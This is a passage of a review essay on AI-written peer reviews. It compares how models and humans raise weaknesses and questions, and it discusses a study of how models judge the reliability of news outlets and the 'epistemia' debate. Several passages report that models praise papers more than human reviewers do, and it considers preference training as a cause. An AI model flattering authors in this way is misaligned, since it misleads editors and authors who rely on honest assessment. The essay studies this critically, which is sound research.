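| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.19 | 4.33 | 70% |
| OpenReviewer | 4.03 | 6.25 | 73% |
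| Gemma 3 12B | 6.66 | 7.06 | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.08 | 6.93 | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 7.71 | 10.22 | 93% |

Only DeepSeek-V3, the oldest of the general-purpose models, still wrote fewer weaknesses than human reviewers and more strengths than weaknesses. GPT-5 wrote nearly twice as many weaknesses as human reviewers. Its reviews referred to specific figures, equations and sections about as often as human reviews did, and engaged with a paper's mathematics more often (76% of reviews vs. 43%). Generated reviews are therefore no longer generally short of criticism. Models still wrote more praise than people did, and on average they covered the strengths that human reviewers raised (89%) better than the weaknesses (79%).

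GPT-5's reviews were 2.7 times as long as human ones, so they listed fewer weaknesses per word. A more detailed prompt increased their average length from 1,036 to 1,449 tokens, which suggests that any count of entities or weaknesses partly reflects the instructions.

The coverage figures are probably too high. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 4.33 weaknesses, and 70% of the human reviewers' 5.58 is about 3.9, so nearly every weakness it wrote would have had to match a human one, unless one of its weaknesses often matched several human ones. The judge, Gemma 3 12B, may have accepted loose matches. Żurawicki and colleagues also do not report how well one human reviewer covers another under the same procedure, so it is unclear how good 93% is.

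*PRISM* compared human reviews with five specialised reviewing systems on 600 papers from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. The systems mostly run on small open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about models such as GPT-5.

The systems differed widely on novelty. In reviews by SEA, a model fine-tuned on reviews, 83% of the statements about novelty endorsed the paper's claims, compared with 62% in human reviews and 41% in reviews by DeepReview. Unlike SEA, DeepReview searches for related papers before it writes. This fits the idea that models praise novelty partly because they don't have the related papers, but the two systems also differ in other ways, and these figures don't show whether DeepReview's scepticism was justified.

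*PRISM* also measured what share of a paper's serious flaws each reviewer found. Nobody knows all the flaws in a paper, so the researchers pooled the criticisms from human and generated reviews and kept those that their model judge rated as valid. Reviewer2, a prompting system, found 64.4% of the critical flaws, and human reviewers found 31.1%. The other four systems found between 19.7% and 34.9%. Reviewer2 wrote far more criticisms than the others, so it had more chances to match the pool and contributed more to it. The judge also classified which flaws were critical, and its severity ratings agreed only weakly with those of experts. It found no invented critical flaws in any human or generated review, which is hard to believe.

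*PRISM* also compared the scores of reviews for accepted and rejected papers. The share of critical flaws that human reviewers found was 4.9 percentage points higher for rejected papers than for accepted ones. None of the five systems showed a statistically significant difference on this measure, and *PRISM* concludes that they apply the same standard regardless of a paper's merit.

That conclusion is too strong for Reviewer2. Its difference was 5.8 points in the same direction, slightly larger than the human one, but its results varied so much from paper to paper that chance could explain the difference. For the other four systems, the differences were close to zero or reflected a higher share of flaws found in accepted papers. The test also does not directly repeat the one by Li and colleagues, because it measures a share of the pooled flaws rather than a count. A system that lists twice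 as many flaws for a paper with twice as many would show no difference.

There is still some evidence that the small specialised systems' reviews vary only weakly with the quality of a paper. The evidence for GPT-5 suggests the opposite, since its ratings agreed with human reviewers' ratings about as well as the human ratings agreed with each other. These counts don't measure how much of the criticism is high-level. All ten of the weaknesses GPT-5 listed could be local, and checking this requires labelling each criticism by its function.

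## High-level criticism and questions in reviews of 11,560 papers

Yang and colleagues took 46,748 human reviews of 11,560 ICLR 2025 papers and had Gemma3-27B, an open model, write one review of each paper from its full text. The prompt followed ICLR's usual reviewing instructions. They then split the weaknesses and questions sections of every review into single points and labelled each point by its function.

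Gemma's reviews contained an average of 13.5 weaknesses and 10 questions, compared with 6.9 and 3.3 in human reviews. Most of the results below are shares of all the weaknesses or questions, so a lower share does not always mean a lower number.

Gemma read the PDFs that were on OpenReview when the researchers collected them, and some were probably revised versions. Authors can add a missing detail more easily than they can repair a weak contribution, so high-level problems should make up a larger share of those left in a revised paper. If this affected the results, it probably made Gemma's criticism more high-level than it would have been for the original papers.

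### Five labelling schemes

The schemes come from research on education and argumentation. Two apply to weaknesses and three to questions. The examples below again use the invented paper on predicting hospital readmissions.

Anderson and Krathwohl divided knowledge into four types to classify what students should learn. In reviews, these types describe what a weakness is about. A factual weakness concerns missing or wrong information, and a procedural one concerns how the authors did something. A conceptual weakness concerns the theory, assumptions, contribution or interpretation. A metacognitive weakness concerns how the authors see their own work, including its limits and its significance for the field. An example of a metacognitive weakness is "The authors recommend the program to all hospitals without acknowledging that they tested it in only one."

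Yang and colleagues call conceptual and metacognitive weaknesses high-order critique, which corresponds closely to high-level criticism. For each paper, they calculated:

high-order critique rate = (conceptual weaknesses + metacognitive weaknesses) / all weaknesses

If the human reviewers of the hospital paper raise 28 weaknesses, 10 of them conceptual and 3 metacognitive, the rate is 13/28, or 46%. The researchers then averaged the rates over all papers, so each paper counts equally regardless of how many weaknesses its reviewers raised.

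Each weakness is scored from 1 to 5 using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of the parts of an argument. A claim alone scores 1. Otherwise, the highest part present sets the score, with 2 for data, 3 for a warrant, 4 for backing and 5 for a rebuttal. For example, a reviewer might write, "The test is too narrow. All 4,000 patients came from one hospital, and hospitals differ in when they send patients home, so the accuracy may not carry over." The first sentence is the claim, the single hospital is the data, and the difference between hospitals is the warrant, which explains why the data support the claim. This weakness scores 3. Backing could be an earlier study in which accuracy did not carry over, and a rebuttal would deal with a counterargument. Qualifiers such as "may" do not affect the score.

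An argument with certain parts can score high even if those parts are incorrect or the problem doesn't matter. For example, a carefully argued complaint about font sizes could score 5.

The other three schemes apply to questions:

- Graesser's question depth, from research on tutoring, has three levels: shallow, intermediate and deep. "Why would a patient's blood tests predict a return within 30 days?" is deep, because it asks for an explanation.
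- The SOLO taxonomy has five levels that depend on how many elements a question involves and whether it connects them. "If the hospital already keeps its sickest patients longer, does the 85% accuracy partly reflect those decisions?" is relational, the second-highest level, because it connects the hospital's practice with the result.
- Hattie's feedback model distinguishes questions about a specific task, about the reasoning process, and about future improvement, which it calls feed-forward. "Could you test the program on the records of a second hospital?" is feed-forward, because it points the authors to a concrete revision.

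In the main analysis, Gemma did both the reviewing and the labelling. People checked 300 of its labels, and Cohen's kappa for the main measures ranged from 0.31 to 0.58. Another open model, Qwen3-32B, reached 0.62 to 0.79 on the same points and agreed with people better on every measure, so it would have been a better choice for the labelling. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen as the reviewer, as the labeller and as both. Most of the differences kept their direction, so the directions are more trustworthy than the exact sizes.

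### What the weaknesses were about

The table shows the main differences between Gemma's reviews and the human ones. The effect size is 1 if Gemma's reviews scored higher on every paper, −1 if they scored lower on every paper, and 0 if the differences in the two directions balanced out.

| | Gemma minus human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| High-level weaknesses | −7.2 percentage points | −0.50 |
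| Argument depth (1 to 5) | +0.17 | +0.33 |
| Deep questions | +5.6 percentage points | +0.32 |
| Relational questions | +13.5 percentage points | +0.72 |
| Revision-guiding questions | −5.9 percentage points | −0.33 |

High-level points made up 45.1% of the weaknesses in the human reviews and 37.9% of those in Gemma's. This gap was similar for accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers. Gemma's criticism was more often procedural.

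Labelling errors may hide part of this gap. In 22% of the cases they checked, people disagreed with Gemma on whether a weakness was high-level. If these were all Gemma's mistakes, equally common in both directions and in both groups of reviews, they would have shrunk a true gap of about 13 points to the observed 7.2. But a model may also label its own wording differently from human wording, which could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

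Some of the human reviews may have been written with help from language models. ICLR allowed its 2025 reviewers to use them as a general-purpose tool, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* cites estimates that 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at major conferences showed signs of such use. This would tend to make the two groups of reviews more alike.

Other research gives mixed support. Shin and colleagues found that models neglected novelty, which is supporting evidence because doubts about novelty concern a paper's contribution. But *PeerCheck*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 favoured terms related to theory. That could be a sign of more conceptual criticism, although a request for one more proof also contains such terms.

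Gemma's reviews contained more high-level criticism than human reviews, although it made up a smaller share of the weaknesses listed. Gemma listed 13.5 weaknesses per review, of which roughly five were high-level, while a human reviewer wrote roughly three high-level ones. An author reading Gemma's review would have to pick out the high-level criticism from eight or nine local points. The old complaint that generated reviews lack high-level criticism therefore doesn't fit Gemma well.

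Gemma's arguments were also more explicit, with an average depth of 1.752 compared with 1.581 for the human reviewers. Most of this difference came from warrants, which Gemma included 12 percentage points more often. It was hardly more likely than the human reviewers to add wider context or answer a counterargument.

Both averages are low. Every supported weakness scores at least 2, so the human average of 1.581 means that at least 42% of the human weaknesses were scored as bare claims, which say that something is wrong without giving a reason. For Gemma, the minimum is 25%.

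Yang and colleagues also combined the two labels into an "expert-like" rate, the share of weaknesses that are both high-level and well argued. Gemma scored slightly higher, at 11.5% compared with 9.1%. However, the paper defines this measure in two ways. In the text, a high-level weakness qualifies if it includes a warrant, backing or a rebuttal, but the formula excludes those with only a warrant. The results fit the text better, because Gemma's main advantage was in warrants, and the differences in backing and rebuttals were probably too small to put it ahead.

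### Deep questions and probing questions

Gemma's reviews contained far more questions than ReviewAdvisor's had in 2021, and more of them were deep or relational than in the human reviews, where most questions concerned a single element of the paper. This contradicts the common complaint that models produce only superficial questions, at least if depth means asking for explanations and connections.

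None of the three schemes measures whether a question is probing, though. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asks reviewers to explain how possible responses would change their evaluation. To label questions on that basis, annotators would have to consider the answers as well as the question.

In the hospital example, "What share of the patients came back?" would probably count as shallow because it can be answered with one number. It also involves only one element and concerns a specific task. Yet the answer could make the main result worthless. "How do the choice of a 30-day window, the hospital's discharge policy and the program's assumptions about recovery interact?" would do well on depth and complexity because it connects three parts of the study and requires an explanation, but it is hard to think of an answer that would change the verdict.

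Gemma's questions guided revision less often than human reviewers' questions did, though this is not clearly a fault. ICLR's reviewer guide separates advice on improving a paper from questions, so a reviewer who follows it closely could ask fewer questions that contain suggestions.

The comparison also depends on where reviewers put their comments. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* examined reviews of 50 ICLR 2026 papers and found that people attached an explicit recommendation to 69% of the weaknesses they listed, compared with 97% for Qwen3-VL, 98% for Llama 4 and 100% for GPT-5. These models gave plenty of revision advice under weaknesses, where Yang and colleagues did not look for it. They also asked more often for additional experiments or analyses, which take authors more time than the clarifications and text changes that people more often requested.

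Some of the human reviewers' advantage may have come from a language model. For the same 2025 conference, ICLR (2024) introduced a feedback agent that encouraged reviewers to make vague comments more actionable. Reviewers who followed its suggestions may have turned some of their questions into advice.

### Questions that the paper already answers

A question can also sound deep but be pointless because the paper already answers it. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) call such a question misinformed, as they do a claimed weakness that is incorrect or depends on a false premise about the paper. Fifteen graduate students in AI examined reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023, with three independently rating each point. They found 26.4% of the questions and 15.2% of the weaknesses misinformed.

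Nearly all of the reviews date from before ChatGPT, so these are mistakes by human reviewers. They set a standard for comparison, by which a generated review with one unnecessary question in four would be no worse than a typical human one. They do not show how often a model asks for something the paper already contains.

The figures are rough. The 40 papers yielded only a little over a hundred questions, and the students disagreed fairly often. The students also chose papers that matched their own interests, including well-known work such as ReAct, a method for combining reasoning and actions in language models, so the selection may not represent ordinary submissions.

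Checking a weakness is harder than checking a question, because a weakness can combine true and false premises and leave some of them unstated. In the earlier example, the reviewer's claim that the hospital study covers only 400 patients is false, but the unstated premise that 400 would be too few may well be true. Ryu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out all the premises of each argument and used a logic program to check that the conclusion followed from them. The students then rated the premises one by one.

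The researchers also tested whether eight language models could find the misinformed points themselves. Judging the premises separately helped a great deal, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 score for arguments from 0.137 to 0.466, but the results were still modest. GPT-5 found about 62% of the questions that the students considered already answered. However, nearly half of the questions it flagged were legitimate in the students' view, so a conference that automatically removed every flagged question would lose many good ones.

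There is some evidence that generated questions are worse than human ones when experts check them against the paper. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) had four experts rate questions about ICLR papers without knowing who wrote each question. A question earned one point for effort if it took real thought to answer, one for evidence if it cited specific content, and one for grounding if it was about that paper and not so generic that it could apply to almost any other.

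| | Effort | Evidence | Grounding | Total (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| o3 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with Gemma's lead in deep questions. "Why does the program work better for older patients?" counts as deep because of what it asks for. But it gets no point for effort if the paper's discussion section explains the reason, because a quotation would answer it. An annotator has to know the paper to notice that it contains the answer.

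The table probably overstates the gap between an average human question and an average generated one. Sharma and colleagues started with about 151,000 human questions and kept roughly 15,500 after removing short, repetitive, vague and non-technical ones. They drew the papers from the test portion of this filtered set and describe the human questions in the test as the highest-quality ones. The models wrote only one question per paper, and nobody discarded the weak ones.

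### What an expert prompt changed

Gemma may have given less prominence to high-level criticism only because the prompt didn't ask for it. Yang and colleagues tested this by trying an expert prompt on 600 papers (200 accepted, 200 rejected and 200 withdrawn). They kept the same output format but told the model to concentrate on the importance of the research, its theoretical contribution, its significance for the field, and whether the methods and evidence supported the claims. They also mentioned robustness and alternative explanations.

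| | Human reviews | Standard prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level weaknesses | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Argument depth (1 to 5) | 1.583 | 1.766 | 2.961 |
| "Expert-like" weaknesses | 8.8% | 11.6% | 37.7% |
| Question depth score | 2.28 | 2.36 | 2.35 |
| SOLO complexity score | 2.80 | 3.17 | 3.59 |
| Revision-guiding questions | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

Although the prompt explicitly asked for high-level criticism, the share of high-level weaknesses rose by only 2.9 points, which closed about two fifths of the gap to the human reviewers. The style of argument changed far more. Gemma's lead over the human reviewers in argument depth grew from 0.18 to 1.38. The share of its high-level weaknesses that counted as "expert-like" rose from 31% to roughly 93%, compared with about 20% for the human reviewers.

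Its questions became more complex and guided revision even less often. Yang and colleagues claim this decline only for their main setup, in which Gemma both wrote and labelled the reviews.

To judge whether the prompt made Gemma more like a human reviewer, they calculated the following for each paper and measure:

gap reduction = |standard prompt − human| − |expert prompt − human|

A positive result means that the expert prompt moved the review closer to the human ones. A change counts as substantive convergence if the expert prompt strengthens a type of criticism and also narrows the gap with the human reviews. It counts as formal amplification if the prompt adds features associated with experts, such as explicit support or deep-sounding questions, while the gap grows.

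Yang and colleagues used four combined measures to examine how the expert prompt changed Gemma's reviews. The prompt raised two of them well past the human level: the share of all weaknesses that were high-level and had some support, and the share of high-level weaknesses that had support. It also raised the share of questions that were deep but did not guide revision. The share of questions that were deep, connected several elements and guided revision had started above the human level, and the prompt brought it slightly closer to that level by reducing it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the prompt mostly exaggerated habits Gemma already had.

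The numbers support this description, but "formal" suggests that the added reasoning was empty, and nobody tested that. The measures only compare Gemma with people, who often gave no reasons. Authors can more easily check and answer a high-level criticism when it comes with a reason. If the added reasons were sound, moving away from the human average would be an improvement. To find out, experts would have to judge whether each one was correct.

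The jump in argument depth is also the least certain result. Of all the main measures, Gemma's labels for explicit reasoning had the lowest agreement with people, with a kappa of 0.31. The expert prompt also reduced the number of weaknesses to 7.6 per review. If Gemma merged several short points into fewer long ones, each point would have been more likely to include a reason, and the score would have risen even if the review as a whole contained no more reasoning.

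Because Gemma listed fewer weaknesses, it made fewer high-level criticisms per review even though their share rose. About 40.6% of 7.6 weaknesses is three high-level criticisms, compared with roughly five under the standard prompt, and is about as many as a human reviewer makes. An editor with little time might prefer the shorter list, while an author who wants to find every serious problem might prefer the longer one.

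Testing only one prompt does not show how much instructions can achieve. Systems that divide reviewing into stages, like the one at the AAAI-26 conference, or that generate follow-up questions, like *TreeReview* (2025), may behave differently.

### Larger models

Yang and colleagues tested the small open models Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-32B, but none of the leading closed models. Some later comparisons suggest that the difference matters. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* scored reviews by how abstract they were, with lower scores for more specific comments. On ICLR papers, GPT-5 scored 60.7, making it more specific than the human reviewers, who scored 68.4. The open models Llama 4 and Qwen3-VL were slightly more general than the humans, both scoring about 70.

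GPT-5 also did better on serious problems than on minor ones. It raised 46% of the human reviewers' concerns that a model judge classified as essential, 34% of those classified as recommended and 12% of the minor ones. Llama 4 and Qwen3-VL raised 22% and 26% of the essential concerns. GPT-5's reviews raised a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews, which helps explain its lead over the other models. The number of concerns alone does not explain why it matched essential concerns almost four times as often as minor ones.

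A concern can be essential without being high-level, since a missing control experiment can decide whether a paper is publishable. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez grouped the weaknesses raised by people and three newer models into 14 themes and found that both groups raised several of the major ones. The differences already described, over missing comparisons and computing costs, mostly concern procedural criticism, so they also don't show which group wrote more about a paper's framing or contribution. The seven-point gap that Yang and colleagues measured for Gemma could be smaller or gone in the models of late 2026.

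## The news-outlet experiment and why judgement can be imitated

Labelling a criticism as high-level or local does little to explain how a model reached its verdict. A model might recommend rejecting a paper because the argument fails, or because the paper resembles others that reviewers rejected. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) looks for this difference in how models judge the reliability of news outlets. News outlets suited the study because two organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, already rate thousands of them by explicit rules.

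### How models and people rated the outlets

The study has two experiments. In the first, six models classified 2,286 English-language outlets as reliable or unreliable. The models were Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They saw only the text of each homepage, and the prompt neither defined the two terms nor gave examples. Each model also placed the outlet on a five-point scale from left to right and listed keywords to explain its rating.

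Loru and colleagues used ratings that the two organisations had already published, so no experts took part in the experiment itself. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* lists the nine criteria that NewsGuard's journalists check each outlet against, including whether the outlet corrects its errors and whether it discloses who owns and finances it. Each outlet gets a score from 0 to 100, and 60 or more counts as reliable. Of the 2,286 outlets, 1,188 counted as reliable and 1,098 did not.

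The second experiment gave people and a model the same procedure. The people were 50 Italian speakers with no training in assessing credibility, and the model was Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both followed four steps:

1. Choose five of six criteria and rank them by importance.
2. Look at an outlet's homepage and up to two of its articles.
3. Rate the outlet from 1 to 5 on each chosen criterion.
4. Decide whether the outlet is reliable.

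Gemini worked as a chain of separate agents. One chose the criteria, two fetched the pages, five rated one criterion each, and the last combined the ratings. Each participant rated six Italian outlets in 15 to 20 minutes, or about three minutes per outlet at most. The participants covered 37 outlets in total, but the comparison is limited to 27 because some websites blocked the agents.

### Agreement with the professional raters

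In the first experiment, the models recognised between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on the reliable ones, with GPT-4o mini rejecting 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Loru and colleagues suggest this may be because an outlet's homepage doesn't always show how it handles corrections or who owns it.

Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated 916 of the outlets. The models often agreed with more than 90% of its ratings of high or low credibility, but of the outlets it rated medium, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick called 77% unreliable. These answers are hard to count as errors because the models could only answer "reliable" or "unreliable", and neither is correct for an outlet in the middle.

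In the second experiment, Gemini flagged every outlet that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but it also rejected 77% of those that the participants called reliable. The participants were about as likely to trust an outlet that NewsGuard considers unreliable as one it considers reliable.

Loru and colleagues note that Gemini and the participants agreed strongly on which outlets were unreliable. That agreement means little, because Gemini called at least three quarters of all the outlets unreliable and would have agreed with most negative ratings however people had reached them. The procedure may have contributed to Gemini's harshness. An agent that sees only an outlet's homepage and two articles may give it a low score for openness about its owners because that information is on another page.

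### The political pattern in the errors

The six models' errors also varied with the outlets' political orientation. Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew 40 outlets from each combination of NewsGuard's political and reliability labels, and averaged the error rates over 10,000 draws. The models rated reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than reliable outlets of the centre or left. They tended to overestimate the reliability of centre and left-leaning outlets.

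Loru and colleagues suspect this happens because extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so models confuse legitimate right-leaning journalism with disreputable sites that share its vocabulary. They do not interpret it as a partisan preference. Another possible explanation is that reliable right-leaning outlets tend to score closer to NewsGuard's threshold of 60, which would make them harder to classify whatever their politics. Drawing equal numbers from each group would not correct for that.

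The models' keywords are weaker evidence of a political pattern. Loru and colleagues found that right-leaning keywords appeared almost exclusively in descriptions of unreliable outlets. However, they calculated each keyword's leaning from the models' own political labels for the outlets it described. If most of the outlets a model rates as unreliable are on the right, even a neutral word such as "propaganda" will come out as right-leaning. Both "trump" and "biden" were prominent among the words that models linked to unreliability, so political content in general may have counted against an outlet.

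### Which criteria people and Gemini preferred

The six criteria were factual accuracy, ownership transparency, author accountability, diversity of perspectives, manipulative language and professional writing. Nearly all the participants put factual accuracy first, as did Gemini in nearly all its runs. But Gemini consistently ranked ownership transparency among its top three, while the participants rarely chose it and often put it last. The participants gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

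Gemini was closer to the professionals on ownership, since NewsGuard checks who owns an outlet. The participants favoured features visible on the page. Loru and colleagues connect this with earlier psychological research in which people found fluent text more truthful. If a preference for surface cues is the sign of an imitated judgement, the participants showed it more clearly than Gemini did.

The participants' rankings also varied more than the models', but this does not show that people adapt their criteria to the case. Fifty people with different but fixed opinions would produce the same variety, while repeated runs of one model would resemble each other.

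### The inference to "epistemia"

Loru and colleagues warn of epistemia, "the illusion of knowledge emerging when surface plausibility replaces verification". It occurs when people accept a rating as the result of an investigation because it sounds like one, even though nobody has investigated.

The models often matched the experts' ratings without being given the experts' rules. Their keywords followed stable patterns, with "local news" and "evidence-based" for reliable outlets and "conspiracy" for unreliable ones. Gemini also ranked the criteria differently from people. Loru and colleagues infer from this that the models probably rely on word associations and on patterns from training, whereas people understand the content and reason about it.

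The paper mostly words this as an interpretation, but later accounts are less careful. Sapienza University's press release, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, states as fact that the models do not use critical reasoning. It also says that both people and models judged hundreds of news sites, although the participants rated only 37. Walter Quattrociocchi, who led the research, writes in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that people justified their ratings with external facts, earlier events and experience. But participants in the published experiment gave scale ratings and yes-or-no answers, which cannot support that claim.

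In one test, the models received only an outlet's web address. Gemini's F1 score was 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage, and GPT's was 0.77, compared with 0.79. Giving every outlet the same label would score at most 0.68, so the models clearly used prior knowledge of the outlets or cues in their names. Loru and colleagues conclude that a model's rating may depend more on such prior knowledge than on the text it is given.

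Using prior knowledge can be appropriate in this task. An outlet's reliability depends on its record over many years, and a person who knows that record should use it. A peer reviewer, however, has to evaluate the paper itself. A reviewer who approved the hospital paper because the hospital is famous would have judged the hospital's reputation instead of the paper.

### Can a model guess without the text and still use it?

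A model that can guess an answer without the text may still follow the text when given it. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) tested for these two behaviours separately, using 250 published cancer trials. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether each trial had met its primary endpoint, the main result it was designed to test. They then removed information step by step, and finally edited the abstracts to report the opposite result.

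| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% to 97% |
| Title only | 79% to 88% |
| The paper's identifier (DOI) only | 63% to 67% |
| Abstract with the result reversed | 96% to 99% |
| Reversed result and the original identifier | 95% to 99% |

In the last two rows, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the altered abstract. Always answering that the trial succeeded would be right 58.4% of the time, so the identifier alone gave the models a small advantage. But when the text contradicted what they might have remembered, they nearly always followed the text.

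This weakens the inference from the web-address test, but it doesn't show that the models can judge. An abstract usually states whether the trial succeeded, so the task mainly requires careful reading. A homepage or a weak paper contains no such statement of the verdict.

For news, experiments that hold the article constant do find a strong effect of the source. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed models screenshots of the same articles under different mastheads and asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that can read images, the odds of "yes" were about 550 to 1 in favour for *The New York Times* and 100 to 1 against for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of the eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, although with so few outlets the true value could be anywhere from 0.26 to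 1.

Liao and Cao also varied the quality of the articles and found that the source had about 1.8 times as much influence as the content. They see this as a reliability failure, but their question is about the source. One badly sourced article would not make Reuters untrustworthy, so a sensible person might also give the outlet's name more weight.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking about the story. The researchers gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content, attributed them to different outlets and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets. A model that has to choose between equivalent stories has little besides the outlet to go on, so a test with real articles is more informative. In that test too, the source largely determined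 which story the models selected.

### Stated criteria and actual reasons

Loru and colleagues also treat the criteria that Gemini chose as a clue to how it judges. But the agent that chose them had not yet seen any content, and other agents did the rating. Criteria that a model lists in advance show what it associates with good evaluation, which may have little to do with what drives its verdict.

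Khan and colleagues tested this by asking models which sources they preferred, then comparing the answers with the choices the same models made between stories. How well the two agreed varied widely between models and types of source. When asked, GPT-4.1 Mini appeared to prefer news outlets with fewer followers on X, but it favoured those with more followers when choosing stories.

People's stated criteria have the same weakness. Almost every participant named factual accuracy as the most important criterion, but they had about three minutes per outlet and their ratings barely matched NewsGuard's. Loru and colleagues suggest that participants' choice of accuracy likely reflects deliberate reasoning about content, while Gemini's reflects learned word patterns. The experiment doesn't test this difference, because Gemini and the participants gave the same answer.

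Behaviour may not be able to settle whether models judge or only simulate judgement. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* reports that people could not reliably tell models from humans in short conversations, but leaves open whether this makes the models intelligent or humanlike. If behaving like a person doesn't prove that a model judges as people do, then a model that ranks criteria differently from people may still be judging. Professional fact-checkers also evaluate outlets differently from ordinary readers, and nobody concludes from this that they only simulate judgement.

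Liao and Cao traced Qwen's estimate of an outlet's credibility to a narrow range of the network's layers. When they shifted the model's internal activity along the direction that carried this estimate, the dominance of source over content fell by 41%. This shows that the model uses a learned credibility estimate, which is a more specific explanation than saying that it continues text. It does not show whether using that estimate amounts to judgement.

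### The broader argument and a reply

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the difference lies in how language models work. At each step, a model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and picks one. In their view, no part of this process checks whether a statement is true. They divide human judgement into seven stages and claim that models lack something essential at each: perception, an understanding of situations, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, awareness of their own uncertainty, and values.

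Of these, causal reasoning and awareness of uncertainty matter most for reviewing. A reviewer needs causal reasoning to see that the hospital's program predicts the wrong thing, because they have to think about what would happen if a patient stayed longer. A reviewer who does not know a field should say so or decline, which requires awareness of uncertainty. Loru and colleagues did not test whether models can decline, since both the models and the participants had to choose one of two labels.

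The meaning of epistemia also changes in this paper. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe it as a structural condition, not a psychological quirk, and say it persists even when a system's answers are accurate. In *Scientific American*, however, Quattrociocchi calls it a flaw in how people interpret the models. Better information might correct a flaw in interpretation, but if epistemia lies in the architecture and is independent of accuracy, studies of review quality can't confirm or refute it.

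Quattrociocchi and colleagues do propose tests of a model's reasoning. One is whether its conclusions change when the relevant facts change. The altered cancer abstracts are a simple version of this test, and the three models passed it.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026) reply directly in *Beyond Epistemia*. They accept the warning about fluent answers but object to the comparison behind it, which is between a person with a body, a history, colleagues and institutions that correct mistakes, and a model without the search tools, users and organisations that surround it in practice. They argue that much of the difference between the two follows from comparing them this way. Individual people also mistake correlations for causes and are often overconfident, and science works partly because other people check their claims.

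Cabitza and Colombo propose evaluating the whole arrangement in which people use a model. They compare a doctor who consults a chatbot alone with one who uses a system that retrieves passages from an official guideline, keeps them separate from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict, and requires the doctor to approve each claim. Both doctors may be using the same model, but the second has a much better chance of catching an error.

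The reply is convincing about responsibility, but it is less helpful to an editor who wants to know whether a generated review has missed a fatal flaw. Checking every criticism in the review will not reveal a flaw that the review never mentions, so the model's ability still matters.

### Imitation of typical text

If models do describe better than they judge, one cause could be their training on ordinary text. A model learns to produce the text that usually comes next. This favours standard remarks, which fit almost any paper, over the decisive objection to a particular paper, which may never have appeared in print. If this explanation is right, we would expect models to use stock phrases and give verdicts that follow reputation.

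ReviewAdvisor, a 2021 system, put one stock sentence from its training data into nearly every review it wrote. Liao and Cao found that a news outlet's name affected one model much more strongly than another of about the same size, with ranges of 10.9 and 2.3 on their logarithmic scale. Liao and Cao attribute the difference to the training data, although the two models differ in other ways as well.

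But imitation cannot easily explain why models praise too much. Human reviewers list more weaknesses than strengths, so a model that imitated them closely would do the same. In the figures Żurawicki and colleagues collected, OpenReviewer, a model fine-tuned on human reviews, wrote 1.55 weaknesses for every strength, close to the human ratio of 1.49. The general-purpose models ranged from 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 to 1.33 for GPT-5. Imitating reviewers seems to have made OpenReviewer more critical, so the extra praise probably has another source.

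### Knowledge outside the document

Models rarely criticise a paper's novelty, perhaps because they lack knowledge of earlier work. The entity counts by Li and colleagues fit this explanation, since criticism drew on more outside material than summaries did. If missing knowledge is the main problem, access to relevant sources should improve criticism of novelty far more than it improves summaries.

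In the news experiment, the models similarly had the most trouble confirming that an outlet was reliable, which depends on practices that a homepage may not mention. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) concludes that models need carefully selected background material even when they can reason at length and search the web. A reviewing system with a search tool may therefore still miss a crucial earlier paper.

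This cause doesn't explain every failure. The main flaw in the hospital paper is that its conclusion doesn't follow from its result, and a reader can see that without reading any other research. If a model misses that flaw, giving it more literature is unlikely to help.

### Training on people's preferences

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. If people prefer friendly and thorough answers, the model will become friendlier and more thorough. But someone who has not noticed a flaw in a paper can't reward an answer for pointing it out.

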